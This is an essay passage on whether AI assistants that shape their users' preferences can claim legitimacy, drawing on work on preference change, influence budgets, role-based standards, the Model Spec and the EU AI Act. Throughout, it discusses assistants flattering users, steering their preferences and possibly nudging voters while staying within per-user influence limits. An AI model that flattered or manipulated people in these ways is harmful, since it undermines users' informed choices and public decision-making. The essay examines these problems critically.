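An assistant that arranges a comparison so that its user picks the better product relies on some standard other than her unaided choice. Philosophers, AI researchers, developers and legislators have proposed standards that could replace or supplement users' choices as a ground for legitimacy. But the problem Galbraith raised about purchases can arise for each of these standards. If an assistant can change the standard people use to judge it, meeting that standard is weak evidence that its values are legitimate.

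### Preferences about how preferences change

Folake might wish she enjoyed exercise, which is a meta-preference. She might be glad for an assistant to help her enjoy it by finding her a running club, but not by making her ashamed of her body. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call a preference about how one's preferences form a preference-change preference. They argue that even a change someone wanted can be wrong if it came about in the wrong way.

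Franklin and colleagues separate permissible changes from manipulation. Following Colburn, they accept learning and character planning but reject induced addiction and unconscious influence. They also draw on Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative when it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. They adopt the economist Richard Thaler's objection to "sludge", such as needless steps that make it slow to cancel a subscription.

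A simpler proposal is to go by what people would want if they were calm, well informed and in no hurry. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions already depends on meta-preferences, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. If Ruth trusts her late-night feelings more than her calm daytime judgment, a developer that counts only her daytime preferences has overruled her. A faint wish to be different also should not automatically override a strong current desire.

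An assistant can influence these views too, which was the problem with Arrington's test for advertising. But asking about methods has one advantage over asking about results. By December, Ruth may approve of having become someone who needs encouragement. If she said in January that she didn't want an assistant to praise plans it had reason to doubt, an auditor could search her conversations for such praise without relying on her opinion in December. She would have to be free to revise the instruction, to avoid the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warned about. The assistant might influence the revision, but a waiting period or a talk with her sister first would make that harder.

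### A budget for influence

A developer could also limit how much an assistant changes its user's preferences, whatever she thinks of the result. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that people form their preferences partly by interacting with the things around them, so an assistant they use for years is bound to affect those preferences. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, but only within several constraints, including one they call bounded influence.

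To apply this constraint, a designer first picks a baseline policy, which describes what would happen otherwise. In some settings that might mean very little intervention by the AI. At each time t, the designer then measures a gap:

gap(t) = distance between the preferences expected with the assistant and those expected under the baseline

The assistant has to stay within two limits:

total of all the gaps over the period ≤ B

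gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is a cumulative budget and δ is a cap on the gap at any one time.

Suppose we score Ruth's preference for agreement over scrutiny from 0 to 100, and it would stay at 40 for four months under the baseline. The designer sets a budget of 24 and a cap of 10. The table shows three possible assistants.

| Effect on Ruth | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Largest gap | Total of gaps | Within both limits? |
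|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds slowly | 43 | 46 | 48 | 49 | 9 | 26 | No, over the budget |
| Jumps, then fades | 52 | 44 | 41 | 40 | 12 | 17 | No, over the cap |
| Levels off | 44 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 6 | 22 | Yes |

The budget catches a slow build that never reaches the cap. A developer that tested only single conversations would probably miss it.

The arithmetic also has some odd results. Because the budget counts the gap afresh each month, the assistant that levels off would exceed it in the fifth month, with a total of 28, without changing Ruth any further. Any lasting change, however small, eventually uses up a fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. Ruth could swing from 9 points below the baseline to 9 points above within a month and stay under a cap of 10. The formula also compares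 expected preferences, so an assistant equally likely to raise her score by 20 or lower it by 20 would have a gap of zero.

The choice of baseline matters more than any of this. Suppose that without this assistant Ruth would have used a rival whose effect builds slowly, as in the first row. The assistant in the first row then has no influence against that baseline. An assistant that left her at 40 throughout would exceed the budget, with gaps of 3, 6, 8 and 9.

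Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention can limit manipulation but suits people badly when their preferences already reflect something harmful, such as addiction. A counsellor who helped a gambler lose interest in gambling would use up the budget as quickly as a casino that increased that interest, because the limits apply regardless of direction.

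A popular assistant could shift the baseline. If most of Ruth's colleagues use it, the rest still spend their days with people it has influenced. A researcher who estimated the baseline from non-users would then include part of the assistant's effect in it.

Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, reflective endorsement, requires that the user not reject what happened when she looks back with the preferences she has at the end. A system could meet this constraint most easily by changing those preferences. Their epistemic integrity constraint is more robust. It requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not grow, on average, while she uses the system. Some Claude users adopted false beliefs in conversation and still rated those conversations highly. They would probably endorse what happened, but the evidence against their beliefs doesn't depend on what they think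 of the assistant. Kanwal and Tran limit this constraint to matters of fact, so a developer can't use it to decide whether Ruth ought to enjoy praise.

They present all this as a starting point and leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. Someone has to decide these things, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one person's numbers to another's.

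### Standards for the job

Patients can choose a hospice, but they don't each decide what counts as competent nursing. Folake answers to standards that nurses, doctors, patients and regulators have argued over for decades, and a patient who likes her can't release her from them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

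They point out that training on human feedback already works partly this way. Developers usually ask raters how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, not whether they would enjoy receiving it. A rater who marks an answer as helpful is judging how well it does a job, much as a driving examiner judges a turn regardless of where the examiner wants to go. On this view, developers use the ratings as evidence about a standard rather than aiming to satisfy the raters.

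Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal of a good general-purpose assistant. It doesn't presume to know what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values grow and change without manipulating them, and it takes other people's interests into account. If she wanted to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade her. Ruth's agreeable assistant falls short of this ideal because it told her she knew her own mind before finding out whether she could pay her rent.

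Negotiation matters because a majority can be content with something that wrongs other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Copyright holders might still reasonably claim a veto. For harmful language, a developer might give more weight to the people such language would hurt most, who also tend to know more about its effects. The same reasoning would give Ruth's sister, and the friends of users who never apologise, some say in how readily an assistant sides with its user.

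People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that systems could follow the norms people would have agreed on, and that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. They also see no great loss if each party runs an AI system that suits its own goals, where that system has little effect on outsiders. This last answer gives Ruth back much of her authority, because if flattery harms only its recipient, she could fairly ask why strangers should negotiate over it.

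A producer can also help to define an assistant's role. A company could sell the agreeable assistant as a companion, which we expect to be on our side, and so avoid the standards for an adviser, though users might still consult it about their savings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that AI might eventually help people negotiate new norms, which would let assistants influence the standards for assistants. They recognise that "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists", and that the proposal needs democratic bodies and fair conditions for agreement.

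### Principles for people who disagree

The parties to any such negotiation have to settle what an assistant should be faithful to. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose work Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, distinguishes six possibilities. The table applies them to Ruth, who types "write my resignation letter" at midnight.

| Target | What the assistant might do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write the letter | Taking words literally can defeat their purpose |
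| Intentions | Write one that protects her reference | She may intend something unwise or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Add the praise she has always chosen | Past choices may reflect mistakes or adaptation |
| Informed preferences | Do what she would want if she knew her finances | Well-informed people can still want to harm others |
| Interests | Advise her to wait, if waiting is better for her | People's interests conflict |
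| Values | Do what her own or her society's moral beliefs support | Someone has to decide whose beliefs count |

Gabriel favours a version of the last target that leaves room for the others, so that people direct an AI system within moral limits. The argument from user choice similarly lets people choose within limits on harm. But Gabriel doesn't think that choices can justify the limits or that we need the true moral theory to set them. He thinks people who disagree about morality need a fair way to choose principles, so that no one is simply imposing theirs on the rest.

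People with different values might find principles for an AI assistant that they can all accept in three ways. They may already share some principles for different reasons. For example, one person might support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because rights keep governments in check. They could also ask which principles they would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could deliberate and vote.

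Assistants could gradually influence the values people already share and how they vote. The veil of ignorance is less exposed to this influence, because its conclusions aren't supposed to depend on what anyone currently wants. Someone who didn't know whether she would turn out to be Ruth, Martin or the owner of the company would presumably reject secret steering. Her decision about encouragement is harder to predict, because some users need it and others come to depend on it. Real people still have to work out what she would choose, and they may well ask an assistant for help, which could influence their answer.

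### Limits that developers write for themselves

Some AI companies publish their own principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, posted on 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

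The new text addresses the conflict between pleasing users and overruling them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against both models that optimise for immediate approval and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. It can point out that she may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. An assistant that followed this guidance would tell Ruth how long her savings would last and then, if she still wanted the letter, write it.

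That is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask of a good assistant, but here the producer sets its own limits. According to OpenAI's description, reported by Newsroom America, the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec remains the only source of root-level instructions, which neither developers nor users can override. The company also chose its own red lines in an earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), such as never helping anyone commit acts of violence. OpenAI is therefore deciding how much encouragement is good for users, even though it earns more when they use its assistant more.

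Newspapers write their own editorial codes, and we don't usually call those codes illegitimate. Ruth can't change a published standard like the Spec by enjoying praise, and outsiders can use it to compare what a model does with what its maker said it should do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for having the document is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules for an earlier version. They were not a representative group, but their views led to some changes, which OpenAI chose.

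Publishing a standard doesn't ensure that models meet it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, relays OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and a decision like Ruth's is difficult. OpenAI can also revise the Spec whenever it likes. If it does so partly in response to what users enjoy, an assistant that has changed its users' tastes will have some influence on the next version.

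### A legal minimum

Legislators can set limits that a developer cannot rewrite. Franklin and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. Article 5 of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it can apply when a system distorts people's behaviour even if that was not the objective. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

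Its conditions are strict. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that deceived pensioners into a worthless investment would plausibly meet these conditions. Ruth's assistant probably would not, since it praised her openly and she had wanted to resign before she asked. Even to bring a case, she would have to show what she would have done without the assistant, which is Kanwal and Tran's baseline problem.

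The ban therefore works better as a minimum standard than as a test of good values, because an assistant that obeys it may still be a poor adviser. An assistant that breaks it has no claim to legitimacy. The law is also fairly safe from any single conversation, since flattery in Ruth's chats with her assistant won't change how the regulator reads the Act. Over ten years, though, assistants might change what voters ask of lawmakers.

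### From flawed choices to public decisions

Many readers of Galbraith have concluded that if buyers' choices are a poor guide, the public should decide instead. Hayek denied that the creation of wants could justify coercion. The conclusion needs evidence that a ministry or a majority would choose better for Ruth than she does, and showing that she chooses badly doesn't provide it. Most people know less about her job than she does, and they won't have to live on her savings.

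Voting is open to the same objection as buying, because voters use assistants too. If a product has shaped the preferences that people use to judge it, their purchases are weak evidence in its favour, and they vote with those same preferences. They may be even less careful as voters than as buyers. Someone who picks a bad assistant suffers for it and can switch, but one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter has less reason to question what her assistant told her.

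There is some evidence that everyday technology affects people's politics. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections in which people who stayed off Facebook followed the news less and became less polarised. Facebook is not an assistant, though, and less polarised people don't necessarily vote differently. Lyu and colleagues' rule-based model also appeared to indirectly lower people's support for some possible laws. Neither study shows that an assistant has changed the result of an election, but even a small influence can matter.

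Voting can magnify a small influence or cancel it, depending on how close the vote is. Suppose a country votes on whether to make developers publish how often their assistants agree with users, and 51 percent would vote yes without any influence from assistants. If assistants lead 2 voters in every 100 to switch from yes to no, the proposal fails for everyone. In a market, the same shift would change the choices of 2 percent of customers, and the other 98 percent could carry on as before. If support had started at 60 percent, the proposal would have passed despite the switch.

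A limit on influence over each user wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because an assistant could stay well within the limit for every person and still push millions of voters slightly in the same direction. The developers would have a direct interest in the result.

Defenders of public decision-making reply that politics involves more than counting preferences. People can subscribe to an assistant without giving reasons, but to persuade others they have to give reasons that others can examine. If a man at a public meeting says he trusts his assistant because it is impartial, someone can show him how often it takes its users' side. Sen relied on public reasoning partly to allow this kind of scrutiny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want developers to justify an assistant's standards to everyone those standards affect, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

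Debate helps less if everyone arrives with the same reasons. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less varied. The same might happen to political argument, though the research was about creative work. Forty people at a lively town meeting might then put forward versions of three arguments that one assistant suggested.

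Politics also gives people ways to contest an influence after they discover it. A legislature can compel a company to hand over records that no customer could obtain, journalists and opposition parties gain by exposing manipulation, and voters can reverse a decision at the next election. A follower of Hayek would answer that rival companies also gain by exposing each other, and that customers can change their minds without waiting for an election. Whether politics or competition works better probably depends on the case, because competitors have little reason to expose a habit they share, such as flattery, and governments have little reason to expose an assistant that flatters them.

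The reply that concedes most to Hayek is that the public can govern the conditions under which people form preferences and leave the preferences alone. Voters could require independent tests, ban undisclosed payments for recommendations, and give people a right to move their data. None of these rules requires deciding whether Ruth ought to like encouragement. They do restrict developers, but someone worried about coercion has less reason to object to them than to a ban on agreeable assistants. Sugden's conditions for public offers have a similar aim.

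The line between conditions and preferences is not always clear. A rule requiring an assistant to ask for the user's view before giving advice would govern how people form opinions, but it would also favour people who enjoy reflecting over those who want a quick answer. Kanwal and Tran argue that no way of structuring interaction is neutral, and point out that democracies already shape preferences on purpose by teaching children fairness and tolerance. Hayek admired schools that taught a love of literature, so he could hardly object to all such shaping. But the voters who choose the conditions will have formed their views under the existing ones, with their assistants' help.

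Laws that expire unless legislators renew them would give later voters a chance to correct this, and so would panels that include people who use different assistants or none. Neither would produce voters unaffected by technology, but markets don't have unaffected customers either. Suppose the law on publishing agreement rates passed, and Ruth read that her assistant sided with its users nine times in ten. A defender of consumer sovereignty could say that she was now well placed to choose for herself and that voters should let her. An opponent could reply that she would never have seen the figure if voters had left its publication to the market.
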